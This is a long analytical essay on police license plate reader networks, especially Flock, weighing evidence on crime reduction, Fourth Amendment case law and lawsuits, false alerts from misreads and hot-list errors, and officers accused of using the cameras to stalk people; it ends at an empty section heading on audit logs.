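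Timing is a similar problem in San Francisco, Lehman's opening example. City leaders say the cameras helped bring about a dramatic fall in car crime, Rosalsky reports in *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* (2026). Thefts from vehicles fell 78 percent there between 2022 and 2025, against 37 percent across California. But *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, dates the sharp drop to September 2023, when the city began targeting organized theft crews and the people who bought stolen goods from them. The cameras came later, and property crime was already down 33 percent on the year before when the City of San Francisco announced the first 100 of 400 planned readers. So the cameras can't have started the fall, though they may have helped keep crime down.

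On this evidence, fixed plate readers probably reduce car theft, perhaps by around 5 percent, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce other crimes. Lehman's "probably" is therefore optimistic for crime in general, though it is reasonable for car theft.

### A police camera at the front door

Fox doesn't dispute these numbers, but he asks Lehman to imagine that the police have put a high-resolution camera on a pole, pointed at his front door. It would discourage burglars and help catch any who came. It would also show what packages arrived, when Lehman walked the dog and when the children left for school. Fox argues that if preventing crime were enough to justify surveillance, Lehman should welcome the camera.

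A camera pointed at a home records one household all day, people as well as cars, while a plate reader on a road photographs every passing car for only an instant. Most people also expect more privacy at home than in traffic.

But the example is a problem for Mangual's argument that people have no right to avoid being photographed in public. A front door is usually visible from the street, so by that argument the police may film Lehman's door too. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must object to something other than the photograph, presumably the constant watching and the record that police keep. A network of plate readers has some of the same features, as the example of the nurse's week showed, even though no camera was pointed at the nurse's house.

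Lehman could reasonably reply that the camera at the door would take away much of one family's privacy to prevent, at most, a burglary or two. A camera on a main road takes much less from each driver and might catch a thief from anywhere in the city. Someone who weighs the loss of privacy against the benefit can consistently reject the first and accept the second. This reply weakens as a city adds cameras, because a dense enough network would reveal nearly as much about a family's comings and goings as the camera at the door.

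### Preventing all crime and preventing some

Fox's second argument is that a free society has to accept some risk, because preventing all crime would mean confining everyone.

This is true, but Lehman never proposed to prevent all crime. He wants some surveillance, with limits, so he can agree with every step of the argument. The same reasoning would count against police patrols, since more patrols also prevent more crime, and Fox doesn't suggest that patrols lead to universal confinement.

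The argument is more useful as a demand that Lehman say where he would stop. Every additional camera and every additional week of storage will help solve some case somewhere, so the benefits alone never give a reason to stop. Lehman's 30-day limit is a partial answer, but he needs a reason for choosing 30 days over 7 or 90. Fox's real objection seems to be that no such limit will last, because officials abuse their power and local camera systems merge into national ones. Evidence of misuse and wider sharing would support these predictions about police and companies far better than an imaginary country under lock and key.

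### Whether any benefit could change Fox's mind

Fox sometimes seems to weigh costs against benefits. He writes of a "critical trade-off" and a "baseline of risk", and quotes Benjamin Franklin's warning against giving up "essential liberty" for "a little temporary safety". That warning would have less force if the safety were large and lasting, but Fox never estimates how much safety the cameras provide. But he also treats liberty as a constraint that no reduction in crime can override. He calls the idea that "state convenience outweighs individual freedom" an authoritarian premise, and argues that the Constitution limits government efficiency on purpose.

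"State convenience" is an unfair name for what Lehman is defending. Preventing a car theft mainly benefits the car's owner, and someone who can't get to work because a thief took their car has lost some freedom of movement too.

Because Fox treats liberty as a constraint, his case holds even if better studies confirm the 11 percent. But this approach also requires him to show that the liberty the Constitution protects includes driving around without the police keeping a record, and in this article he mostly assumes that it does.

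Lehman's argument, by contrast, depends on the numbers, which are easier to judge for a single town. Suppose the town with 200 car thefts has 23 cameras, each making the network's average of about 5,500 readings a day. It would store some 46 million readings a year and prevent perhaps 10 to 22 thefts. Nobody would ever look at most of those readings. Preventing those thefts may justify storing them if the harm lies only in misuse, as Lehman tends to assume, but it does not if the record itself is harmful, as Fox believes.

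Lehman's side may do best to defend the alerts and give up long retention. Finding stolen cars and abducted children mostly takes alerts, while long retention mainly helps with past crimes, where the evidence of a benefit is weaker. Mourtgos and Adams measured when cameras arrived, not how officers used them, so their study can't show how much of the fall in theft would remain if a town kept the alerts but quickly deleted every reading that didn't trigger one. Fox would still object to false alerts under that policy, but he would have far less reason to call the system a panopticon.

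## Whether searching the database needs a warrant

Fox assumes that the Constitution protects people from a police record of where they drive. The Fourth Amendment doesn't mention location, so anyone who wants to require warrants for Flock searches has to build the case from Supreme Court decisions about older ways of tracking people. The argument has four premises:

1. People keep a protected interest in the whole of their movements, even though anyone could have seen each one.
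2. Stored plate readings reveal enough of that whole to intrude on the interest.
3. A police query of those readings is a Fourth Amendment search even when a company holds the data.
4. A search of this kind needs a warrant.

The Supreme Court accepted the first premise in 2018 and built on it in June 2026. Lower courts mostly disagree about the second.

### From a radio beeper to a phone

To decide what counts as a search, courts ask whether a person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. The test comes from Katz v. United States (1967), in which federal agents recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth. Until then the Supreme Court had mostly asked whether officers trespassed on someone's property, but in Katz it held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places".

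At first, this test gave drivers little protection. In United States v. Knotts (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court found no search, because a car on a public road is in plain view. FBI director Patel relied on much the same idea when he defended plate readers to senators. But the defendant in Knotts had warned that the police would soon be able to watch any citizen, and the justices replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply to more advanced surveillance.

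In United States v. Jones (2012), the Supreme Court considered a case in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for four weeks. The Court based its decision on the trespass involved in attaching the device, and that reasoning doesn't apply to a camera on a pole. But five justices also concluded that the tracking invaded the driver's privacy, even though the car was in public. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that people could reasonably expect the police not to follow a car for weeks, because doing so used to be so difficult and expensive.

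Under the aggregation argument, a collection of sightings can be private even if no single sighting is. A majority of the Supreme Court adopted this argument in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Police investigating store robberies had obtained records of which cell towers a suspect's phone connected to, which gave an average of 101 locations a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, and left open whether obtaining a shorter period would be.

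On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court closed most of that gap for phones in *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and police had no suspect. They got a warrant ordering Google to hand over location data for phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Apart from the warrant, this search closely resembles Neily's example of looking for an unknown robber's car.

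Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the government's argument that two hours was too short to count as a search. She reasoned that police could choose any two hours from a record of everything, so the short period did little to limit their power. She added that even a brief look can reveal who visited a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a gun show.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had carried out a search, but for different reasons, and three justices dissented. Gorsuch asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer could have followed him for the same time without a warrant. The best answer is that an officer has to decide beforehand whom to follow, while stored records let police wait until after the event and then follow anyone.

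### How much a plate reader reveals

Chatrie doesn't settle the question for Flock, because Kagan gave two reasons for setting Knotts aside. First, a beeper is crude compared with a phone. Second, the officers in Knotts watched only public roads, a fact Kagan called "crucial" to that decision, while a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Flock's network is much more powerful than a beeper, but its cameras record mostly roads.

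The fact that cars travel on public roads doesn't fully settle whether a search needs a warrant, though. The GPS device in Jones also tracked a car in public, and Kagan cited the five justices' view of that case with approval. The Supreme Court has yet to decide a case about a method that covers everyone and reveals past movements but can't track people once they park.

Flock Safety argues in *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) that its cameras make separate observations at fixed places, unlike technologies that log a person's location continuously. The difference is real, since the nurse's car passed a camera five times between Monday and Thursday, while a phone like Carpenter's would have logged about 400 locations in those four days.

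But the number of locations doesn't explain the result in Chatrie. Google recorded a position about every two minutes, so two hours produced around 60 points. A month of Flock readings for one car can produce about as many. If collecting 60 points counts as a search because police could have asked for more, a court can't dismiss the month of readings just because there are only 60. It would have to find that the whole Flock database reveals too little, which is harder to argue about a national network than about one town's cameras.

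### The Oklahoma and Alabama rulings

In early October 2026, a federal judge accepted the argument against Flock for the first time. According to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz looked up Melissa Kyle's SUV and found more than 50 sightings over a month, which traced it from Missouri through Oklahoma toward the California-Arizona border and back. Officers found 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

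Alaniz had no warrant and, in Judge Sara Hill's view, no apparent reason for the query except the car's California plate. Hill ruled that the query was an unconstitutional search and threw out the evidence. She called the practice "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and said that looking up a month of a car's past locations is different from an officer seeing its plate at one moment. The drugs didn't affect the legal question because, as Kagan wrote in Chatrie, whether something is a search doesn't depend on what it finds.

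Flock expected the ruling to be appealed and reversed, according to *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026). The company said Hill had gone against most decisions in similar cases, including recent ones in Oklahoma.

In late November another federal judge, Bill Lewis in Alabama, reached the opposite result. The defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, had asked Lewis to follow Hill and exclude evidence from a plate reader query. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and relied on the rule from Knotts that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. Lewis wrote that a Flock reading is only "a snapshot" of a car's location at one time and that the system collects and keeps little information.

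Lewis also objected that a court must judge Flock as it works now. Hill had warned that plate readers could become like a fleet of drones over a city, missing no vehicle's movement. Lewis was right that this was speculation, but the 50 sightings of Kyle's car were already in the database. His point about the small amount of information is also weaker after Chatrie, since Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies whatever the "quality or quantity" of the information. His argument about public roads is stronger, and Kagan's opinion gives it some support.

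Other courts have divided too. An Ohio court also ruled that police need no warrant, according to Frank's *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants For Flock Camera Data* (2026). A judge on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio had earlier called the issue "close and difficult" in *United States of America v. Lawrence Sturdivant*, a robbery case in which police searched plate reader databases without a warrant.

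Commentators disagree about how courts will rule. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, thinks recent federal and state decisions indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. A month earlier, Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma* (2026) was more pessimistic about the challengers' chances. More rulings still favor Flock, but many of them came before Chatrie, when judges could find no search because the amount of location data was small. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other judges, so the appeals courts will matter more. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, heard argument on the issue in early October.

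### The lawsuits in Norfolk and San Jose

Hill and Lewis ruled on evidence in criminal cases. In Norfolk, Virginia, two drivers who faced no criminal charges, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city over its whole camera program. Their lawyer, Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice, argued in the institute's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk's License Plate Reader Surveillance* (2026) that the government can't monitor people's daily movements without a warrant.

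Judge Mark Davis ruled for Norfolk on January 27, 2026. In *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), he noted that courts had "almost uniformly" found that neither photographing plates on public roads nor keeping and querying a database of the photographs is a search. The city won because its cameras did not capture the whole of people's movements, according to Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk's Flock surveillance cameras don't invade people's privacy* (2026) reports Davis's warning that the city's 176 cameras could violate people's rights in the future.

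The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states. Soyfer and Frommer (2026) presented the drivers' case in *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13, and several groups filed supporting briefs a week later. The ACLU and EFF emphasized the aggregation of location data. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) describes how plate reader systems combine location points, including those of people not suspected of a crime, into large connected databases.

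Davis ruled five months before the Supreme Court found in Chatrie that obtaining a two-hour location record was a search. His finding that the cameras miss much of a person's travel is still relevant, but it is no longer enough to settle the question. The Fourth Circuit had earlier split seven to seven on whether police in Chatrie had carried out a search at all, so the Norfolk appeal could be close.

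EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose in state court in November 2025 on behalf of two nonprofit groups, arguing that warrantless searches of the city's plate readings violate the California constitution. San Jose had nearly 500 cameras and kept readings for a year, so a query there could reveal far more than one in a town that kept them for seven days. Because the claim is under state law, a win could protect drivers in California without settling what the Fourth Amendment requires elsewhere.

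### When a company holds the data

The third-party doctrine is an obstacle to the third premise. Under the doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979, reasoning that customers had taken the risk that the company would tell the police.

In Carpenter, the Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to phone location data. Kagan also refused to extend it in Chatrie, even though users had to turn on Google's Location History themselves and most account holders apparently had not. Google kept prompting people to turn it on, and Kagan thought they were not really "sharing" their movements just by using their phones in ordinary ways.

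Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had chosen to give Google his location. A driver has an even better answer to that argument than Chatrie did. States require license plates, and a passing driver signs no agreement with Flock and has no setting to turn off. The nurse could avoid the cameras only by knowing where they are and staying off those roads.

The third-party doctrine may not matter much when a police department owns the readings, as Flock says its police customers do. The government has then recorded the movements itself, with Flock as its contractor, so the case looks more like Jones than like a bank handing over a customer's records. The argument for a warrant is harder to make when a homeowners' association shares its own camera's readings, because a private owner who offers police a photograph of the street resembles an ordinary witness. The case may be different when the photograph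 goes automatically into a network that police can search whenever they like.

### What a warrant would add

The fourth premise is the least controversial, because police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. They don't need one in an emergency, such as when they are trying to locate a kidnapped child, and Kagan wrote that the ruling in Chatrie did not cast doubt on that exception.

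In an ordinary case, a detective would have to show probable cause and describe the records needed. Alaniz could hardly have done this with only a California plate. The detective in the Clinic Road burglary could probably get a warrant for green wagons near the scene between six and eight o'clock, but might need more evidence to get the nurse's movements for the whole week. The judge might ask how a record from Church Lane on Thursday evening was relevant to a burglary on Tuesday.

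Searches without a suspect are harder to judge legally, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant in Chatrie was valid. Chatrie's lawyers compared its first stage to a general warrant, an open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment forbids. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought at least the later stages were invalid because officers themselves chose whose movements and names to request. A judge could face the same problem with Neily's search for every car near a robbery if police then wanted to trace some of the 40 drivers further.

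A warrant requirement also wouldn't always keep illegally obtained evidence out of court. Under the good-faith exception, judges may admit it if the officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. The trial judge in Chatrie found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under this exception, and Alito thought Chatrie had virtually no chance of getting it excluded. Officers who searched Flock before 2026 could cite a long run of rulings that no warrant was necessary. The exception is less of an obstacle in Norfolk, where the drivers want to stop the searches and have no evidence to exclude.

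### What Cato told the courts

Cato filed briefs in both Chatrie and the Norfolk appeal. Bondank-Harmon, the host of the September podcast, wrote both with Cavedon and Brent Skorup. The briefs support the people whose movements police had searched, but the Chatrie brief starts from a different theory than Kagan's or Hill's.

In that case, Cavedon, Skorup and Bondank (2026), in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, asked the Supreme Court to start with what "search" ordinarily meant at the founding. By their definition, the government searches whenever it investigates in a way designed to reveal private information. In one of their examples, Arizona v. Hicks (1987), an officer moved a stereo to read its serial number. The stereo was already visible, but moving it was a search because it exposed the hidden number.

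The brief also argues from property law that Google's terms and the laws of most states suggest users own their location records, even when Google stores them. It argues that each stage at which Google handed over more data was a separate search that needed its own approval from a judge. The brief treats the Katz privacy test as a poor starting point because judges too often weigh privacy interests in the abstract.

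Gorsuch took a similar approach, concluding that the location records were Chatrie's "effects", which the Fourth Amendment protects by name. He cited Cato's brief on how states treat digital property. No other justice joined his opinion. The majority found that there was a search, as Cato wanted, but kept the privacy test.

The property argument won't help drivers much. Chatrie could read, edit and delete his Location History, but the nurse can't do any of this with a Flock reading, which belongs to the police or another customer. Alito argued that even Chatrie didn't own the historical facts of where he had been. Even if that was unfair to Chatrie, it is a serious problem for a driver, who has no rights over the record.

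Cato's definition of a search is more promising. The nurse's car on Clinic Road was as visible as the stereo, but by Sunday nobody could tell where it had been on Tuesday just by looking at it. The database query revealed that, just as moving the stereo revealed its serial number. The argument is weaker on ownership, because the Fourth Amendment protects people's own "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A city could reply that its detective was looking through the city's own files, whereas the stereo belonged to someone else.

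Cato's brief in the Norfolk case stressed how much police can learn from the cameras. Bondank-Harmon, Skorup and Cavedon (2026), in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, describe nearly 200 readers in 75 clusters, which create a "Vehicle Fingerprint" from details such as bumper stickers and let officers reconstruct a car's past routes. Cavedon (2026), in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk Brief*, states their conclusion in the title, that plate readers "commit Fourth Amendment searches". This argument fits well with aggregation, which came from the privacy test, so drivers may need a test that Cato's lawyers would rather courts didn't start with.

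Cato had already favored a property-based approach in Carpenter, where its lawyers urged the Supreme Court to treat phone records as the customer's property and to rely less on expectations of privacy. Its brief in Williamson, the pole camera case, concerns a device that, like Flock cameras, records what passersby could see.

### Kerr's objection

In a lecture that became Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar at Stanford, argued that judges have two coherent choices. They can treat the use of Flock cameras as always a search, or as never a search on public roads. Most people probably want something in between, but Kerr thinks judges would be uncomfortable applying any such rule.

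A rule based on the number of cameras would encourage police to stay just below the limit. Judges could instead say that a search begins once police put together readings from several cameras, but they would struggle to draw that line, because detectives have always combined information. Kerr pointed out that connecting facts used to count as good police work. He expects courts to move toward the two extremes.

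Kagan's opinion in Chatrie supports Kerr on this. The government had asked for a short period in which police could obtain phone records freely. Kagan asked whether it would last two hours, six hours or six days, and how often it would restart. A court that set a limit of 20 plate readings would face the same questions.

Suppose a town has three cameras, all on the main road, and a detective wants to know whether a suspect's car passed one of them on Tuesday. If every query is a search, the detective needs a warrant to learn what an officer standing beside the road could have written down. That seems excessive, and the "never" rule is more sensible here, at least if the detective queries only the town's own cameras.

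But the detective may also be able to search cameras in other states, as Alaniz did, so counting a town's cameras doesn't measure how much the detective can search. The count can also exaggerate coverage, since Norfolk's nearly 200 readers are in only 75 places. Kerr also worries that police would game the limit.

Now suppose the town has 300 cameras at its junctions, and the nurse's car passes 15 of them a day. A week's query would return 105 readings, roughly as many locations as the phone records in Carpenter contained for one day. The readings would miss everything the nurse did on foot or indoors, but they would show most of the car's regular journeys. Under the "never" rule, an officer could look this up out of curiosity without violating the Fourth Amendment. That is hard to reconcile with the view of five justices in Jones that tracking a car's public movements could invade privacy.

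The broadest version of the view that police always need a warrant would outlaw hot-list alerts, the best-justified use of the cameras. To find one stolen car, the system has to read the plate of every car that passes. If each reading is a search, police would need a warrant for thousands of drivers they don't suspect of anything, and no judge could properly grant one. The emergency exception might cover alerts for abducted children, but probably not for most stolen cars.

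### Whether there is a middle ground after all

One reply to Kerr is that courts can base the rule on what police do instead of how much data they collect. Looking up where a car has been would always be a search, even if it turned up a single reading, but checking a passing car against a list of stolen vehicles would not be. Police couldn't avoid this rule by removing a few cameras, and judges wouldn't have to count readings. The rule also fits Hill's distinction between one sighting and a month of them, and Kagan's view that police conduct a search when they access stored location records.

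This rule still follows Kerr's "always" for historical searches, so the detective in the three-camera town would need a warrant. That drawback is real but smaller than it first appears, because the rule doesn't apply to alerts and the detective could still act at once in an emergency.

A harder problem is that police can use alerts to track someone. If an officer puts the nurse's plate on the department's own hot list for a month, the alerts will show where the car went just as a historical search would, except that the record builds up as the nurse drives. It would be odd to require a warrant for the historical search but not for the alerts. A court could say that alerts need no warrant only when police already have a good reason to look for the car, such as a theft report, but then judges would have to decide which reasons are good enough, which is a smaller version of Kerr's difficulty.

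The dissenters in Chatrie offered another reply. Alito accepted that a rule based on time creates awkward lines, but thought courts had to live with them, as they had since Carpenter protected seven days of phone records. The majority, however, had little patience for time limits, so lower courts are unlikely to create one for plate readers.

Legislators have more freedom because they can set a seven-day limit, or list the crimes that justify an alert, without having to derive either from the Constitution. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Chatrie v. United States* (2026) urged the Supreme Court to avoid an all-or-nothing ruling and to encourage legislation for this kind of surveillance. The model law Whitney presented to the senators takes this approach.

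## Wrongful stops and misuse by officers

If courts required warrants for historical searches but not for alerts, drivers would still have little protection against false alerts. Fox devotes much of his August article to this danger, arguing that the cameras replace human bias with "algorithmic failure." He names Kyle Dausman, Chrisanna Elser and Angela Lipps as people harmed by technical errors, but none of their cases resulted from a misread plate.

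Facial recognition software linked Lipps to a crime in North Dakota, where she had never been, and she spent more than five months in jail. Her case did not involve plate readers. Flock's cameras played a part in the other two cases, but they read both plates correctly, so more accurate cameras would not have helped either driver.

### Misread plates

In April 2024, a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's license plate as a 2, and the system reported his truck as stolen, according to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*. Officers set a police dog on Upchurch and arrested him. *Dragnet Surveillance by Design* (Shahid, 2026) reports that the charges did not stand, but that he lost his job and his home. He settled with the arresting officer for $35,000.

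Officers can catch most misreads by looking at the plate or asking a dispatcher, but only if they act on what they learn. In Gunnison, Colorado, an officer stopped a mother and two teenagers at gunpoint after a camera misread their plate. A dispatcher had already told the officer twice that the car was not stolen, according to Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026). The department later apologized and stopped responding to Flock alerts.

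### Mistakes on the hot list

Fox writes that Flock's cameras kept misreading Dausman's plate, but the local station he cites, 9News, reported a different cause. According to Wilkins's retelling in *Man Trapped in Dystopian Nightmare Thanks to AI Surveillance Cameras*, Colorado's crime database had wrongly connected Dausman's plate to another man's warrant. Colorado plates can contain both the letter O and a zero, and the local police chief said that someone had entered the suspect's plate both ways. Fox lists confusion between O and zero as a typical camera error, which may explain why he attributed this data-entry mistake to the cameras.

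The error was also very hard to correct. After stopping Dausman twice, police in Cherry Hills Village suppressed the alert but could do so only in their own system, according to Guessing Headlights' *Colorado Man Keeps Getting Pulled Over by Police Thanks to a Typo*. Other agencies in the state kept receiving it. Court officials told Dausman that he needed the suspect's name to fix the record, but no agency would give it to him because the case was still active.

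An incorrect plate entry in one state can also lead to a wrongful stop in another. In *Flock's CEO Faced Me After Its Cameras Led to My Wrongful Stop* (Feder, 2026), a car journalist describes how four officers in Minnesota surrounded him and his wife over a Range Rover he was testing. A sheriff's unit in Los Angeles had entered a stolen plate as 34DTM, leaving out some characters. The Range Rover's plate had those five characters plus a 10. The photograph showed the 10, but the officers did not act on the difference.

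Langley told Feder that the FBI's list is a static file with no good way for another department to correct an entry. Flock makes departments set an expiration date for entries on their own hot lists, but the FBI's entries have no such limit. Langley suggested letting any department challenge an entry, which would then be removed unless the department that added it defended it within, say, a week.

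That would be a sensible reform, but Flock could do more without waiting for the FBI. It keeps each suppression local because it doesn't want one town to decide for another. It could still warn officers in the next town that another department had already stopped the car and found the wrong driver.

### Correct readings and wrong conclusions

In September 2025 someone took a package worth $25 or less from a doorstep in Bow Mar, Colorado. Flock's cameras had recorded Elser's green Rivian truck in the town between 11:52 a.m. and 12:09 p.m. on the day of the theft. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that a police sergeant came to her door and told her the case was "a lock". Elser had been visiting her tailor, more than a quarter of a mile from the theft. The sergeant refused to show her the victim's doorbell video. When Elser found it online, she saw the thief run away without getting into a truck.

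The readings were accurate, but they showed only that Elser had driven through town at about the right time, like the 39 innocent drivers on the list in the shop robbery example. Police dropped the charge after she sent them her truck's video and GPS records, her phone's location history and pictures of her at the tailor's. She cleared herself with a much more detailed record of her movements than the police had, and many drivers could not have done the same.

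The sergeant also mentioned that Elser had driven to Bow Mar about 20 times in the past month, which had no obvious bearing on who took the package. Her driving history is now part of a federal lawsuit. Elser says police tracked her for nearly a month before charging her (Iraheta, 2026, *Denver woman files federal lawsuit claiming Flock cameras were misused*).

The case of Lindsey Isaacs, the jailed driver who testified to the Senate, is similar to Elser's, because police mistook her car for one involved in a fatal crash. Reason said her legal ordeal lasted seven months and blamed the officers, who had ignored other evidence, more than the camera that led them to her. Police can make the same mistake with a witness's description, but a network of cameras shows them many more cars they could misidentify, and a time-stamped photograph may seem more conclusive than it is.

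### Unusual trips

Alek Schott was driving home to Houston from a work trip when a Bexar County sheriff's deputy pulled him over near San Antonio, supposedly for drifting between lanes. Schott's dashcam showed that he hadn't. The deputy questioned him for ten minutes and called for a drug dog. Officers said the dog had reacted, kept Schott at the roadside for more than an hour and found nothing in his truck, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025).

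The lane change was a pretext. Plate reader software had flagged Schott's driving pattern as abnormal. In an email to supporters of the Institute for Justice, which represented Schott, Bullock described an Associated Press investigation that grew out of the lawsuit. The investigation found that the Border Patrol and other federal agencies were using plate readers to monitor millions of drivers and asking local police to stop those whose trips looked suspicious.

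Most people who make unusual trips have done nothing wrong, so even when software like this correctly flags a trip as unusual, the flag gives police very little information. Such a flag is also hard to rebut. Upchurch could point to the 7 on his plate, but Schott had no comparable way to show that his trip was normal.

On September 28, 2026, the day before Cato released its podcast, a federal jury found Bexar County liable. Putman (2026) reports in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centered on evidence that Schott had not committed the traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The policy finding matters because a county is not automatically liable for a deputy's actions.

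*Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* (Fox, 2026) calls the verdict "an indictment of the modern mass surveillance dragnet". That goes further than the evidence Putman describes, which concerned the stop. A jury can reject a false excuse for pulling someone over without deciding whether police needed a warrant to monitor the driver's trips. The Institute for Justice announced that the jury had struck down the whole program, but a judge would have to order an end to it.

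The extent of Flock's involvement is also unclear. Koithan (2026), in *Federal jury finds Bexar County Sheriff's Flock surveillance-powered traffic stops unconstitutional*, calls the program Flock's, while Bullock describes a network used by federal agencies.

### How often alerts are wrong

Even a very accurate system can send many false alerts, because police are looking for few of the cars that pass. In a hypothetical town, 100,000 cars pass the cameras and 100 of them are wanted. If the cameras catch all 100 and wrongly match one in 2,000 of the other 99,900, police get about 150 alerts, of which about 50, or a third, are wrong.

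If only 20 of the 100,000 cars were wanted, the same cameras would send 20 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 71 percent of the alerts would be false. A town with few wanted cars can therefore have a higher share of false alerts than a city with the same cameras.

Police in Roseville, California, found that 1,011 of their 1,427 alerts about stolen cars or cars linked to felonies, or 71 percent, were misreads. Carscoops (2026) reported the percentage from records that Business Insider had obtained, and the Roseville Police Department has since published the numbers.

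In Roseville, California, 29 percent of the Flock cameras' alerts were correct. A Jalopnik headline misstated this as the cameras getting license plates right only 29 percent of the time. The cameras may have read nearly all the other passing plates accurately. Roseville may also be unusual. Flock blamed the city's "particularly unique deployment", in which the cameras photograph only the backs of cars. One plate set off false alerts so often that officers learned to ignore it.

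Roseville's police department says none of its 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether it still wants the car. An officer then has to find the car, check the actual plate and read the number back to the dispatcher. This procedure seems to have protected drivers even though the system was usually wrong. In Gunnison, however, an officer ignored a dispatcher who was right.

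Flock advertises 99 percent accuracy. Feder pointed out to Langley that a 1 percent error rate on 20 billion monthly readings would mean 200 million mistakes a month. Langley replied that false alerts matter more, since a misread doesn't always produce one. He is right about that, but he also said that officers question fewer than one in a million alerts, which is hard to reconcile with Roseville. Flock would have had to send more than a billion alerts for that city's misreads alone to fit his figure. Langley may have meant readings, or counted only the errors that officers report to the company.

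Few alerts in Denver lead to an arrest. The Denver Gazette reports that the city's cameras produced 175,916 hot-list matches in one month of 2025, while police made 289 arrests during a 12-month pilot program. Most of those matches could still have been correct, because one listed car can pass many cameras and police don't pursue every match. Nobody seems to have published a reliable national rate of false alerts.

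### Officers who used the cameras to stalk

Wrongful stops often happen because officers trust the system too much. In the stalking cases, the cameras generally worked well, but officers used them to track people they had no legitimate reason to track.

The three Georgia deputies in the podcast's opening were probably from Bibb County. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists three former deputies there who faced stalking charges in August 2026, each accused of using Flock to track someone he was in a relationship with. The Richmond County case that the New York Post mentioned appears to be separate. The podcast's narrator presented the stalking as fact, although it was still an accusation.

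The Washington Post's investigation of officers who misused plate readers is the most detailed, and it appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Reporters reviewed police and court records and found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misuse. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, those people's new partners or women they wanted to meet. In others, authorities had not said who the targets were.

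Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, was one of the 50. He looked up the cars of Marci Bakely, a former girlfriend, and her teenage daughter about 600 times. Bakely couldn't understand why he texted her about trips to the grocery store or the doctor. She checked her walls for hidden cameras and asked a mechanic three times to look for a tracker on her car. Investigators arrested Steffman in November 2025, and he died before trial.

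By early December 2026, the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) listed 279 incidents, including misuse by officers, wrongful stops and problems such as cameras in one Florida county that officials couldn't trace to an owner. Each officer gets a separate entry, so the total rose by three when Little Rock suspended three officers in October. Many entries describe allegations and don't say what the officer was looking for.

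### What the counts can't show

*Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that the same database had 170 incidents in late August, 57 of them in Georgia. The total then grew by more than 60 percent in a little over three months. Misuse itself probably didn't grow that fast. Publicity over the summer led departments and reporters to start reading search logs, and they found cases that had gone unnoticed.

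Georgia's large share may also reflect its enforcement more than its officers' conduct, because a state that investigates and charges officers will appear to have more misuse than one that doesn't. Georgia treats misuse of plate readers as a serious misdemeanor. In Idaho, where misuse is not a separate crime, the attorney general said his office lacked authority to prosecute a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car.

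Flock's defenders prefer to compare the cases with the number of users. The company has 140,000 active users, so the 46 accused officers are about one in every 3,000. David Ulevitch, a partner at the Flock investor Andreessen Horowitz, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small".

But that figure includes only officers who were caught, and the logs often make misuse hard to spot. In Norfolk, officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la", and nobody noticed. An officer who types "inv" while looking for a former partner leaves a record that looks like thousands of legitimate ones.

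Known cases tend to be extreme. A Texas officer allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his former girlfriend and people she knew. Someone who looked up a date's car five times would be much harder to find, so one in 3,000 is best treated as a rough minimum. The true rate could be far higher.

### Whether audit logs prevent misuse

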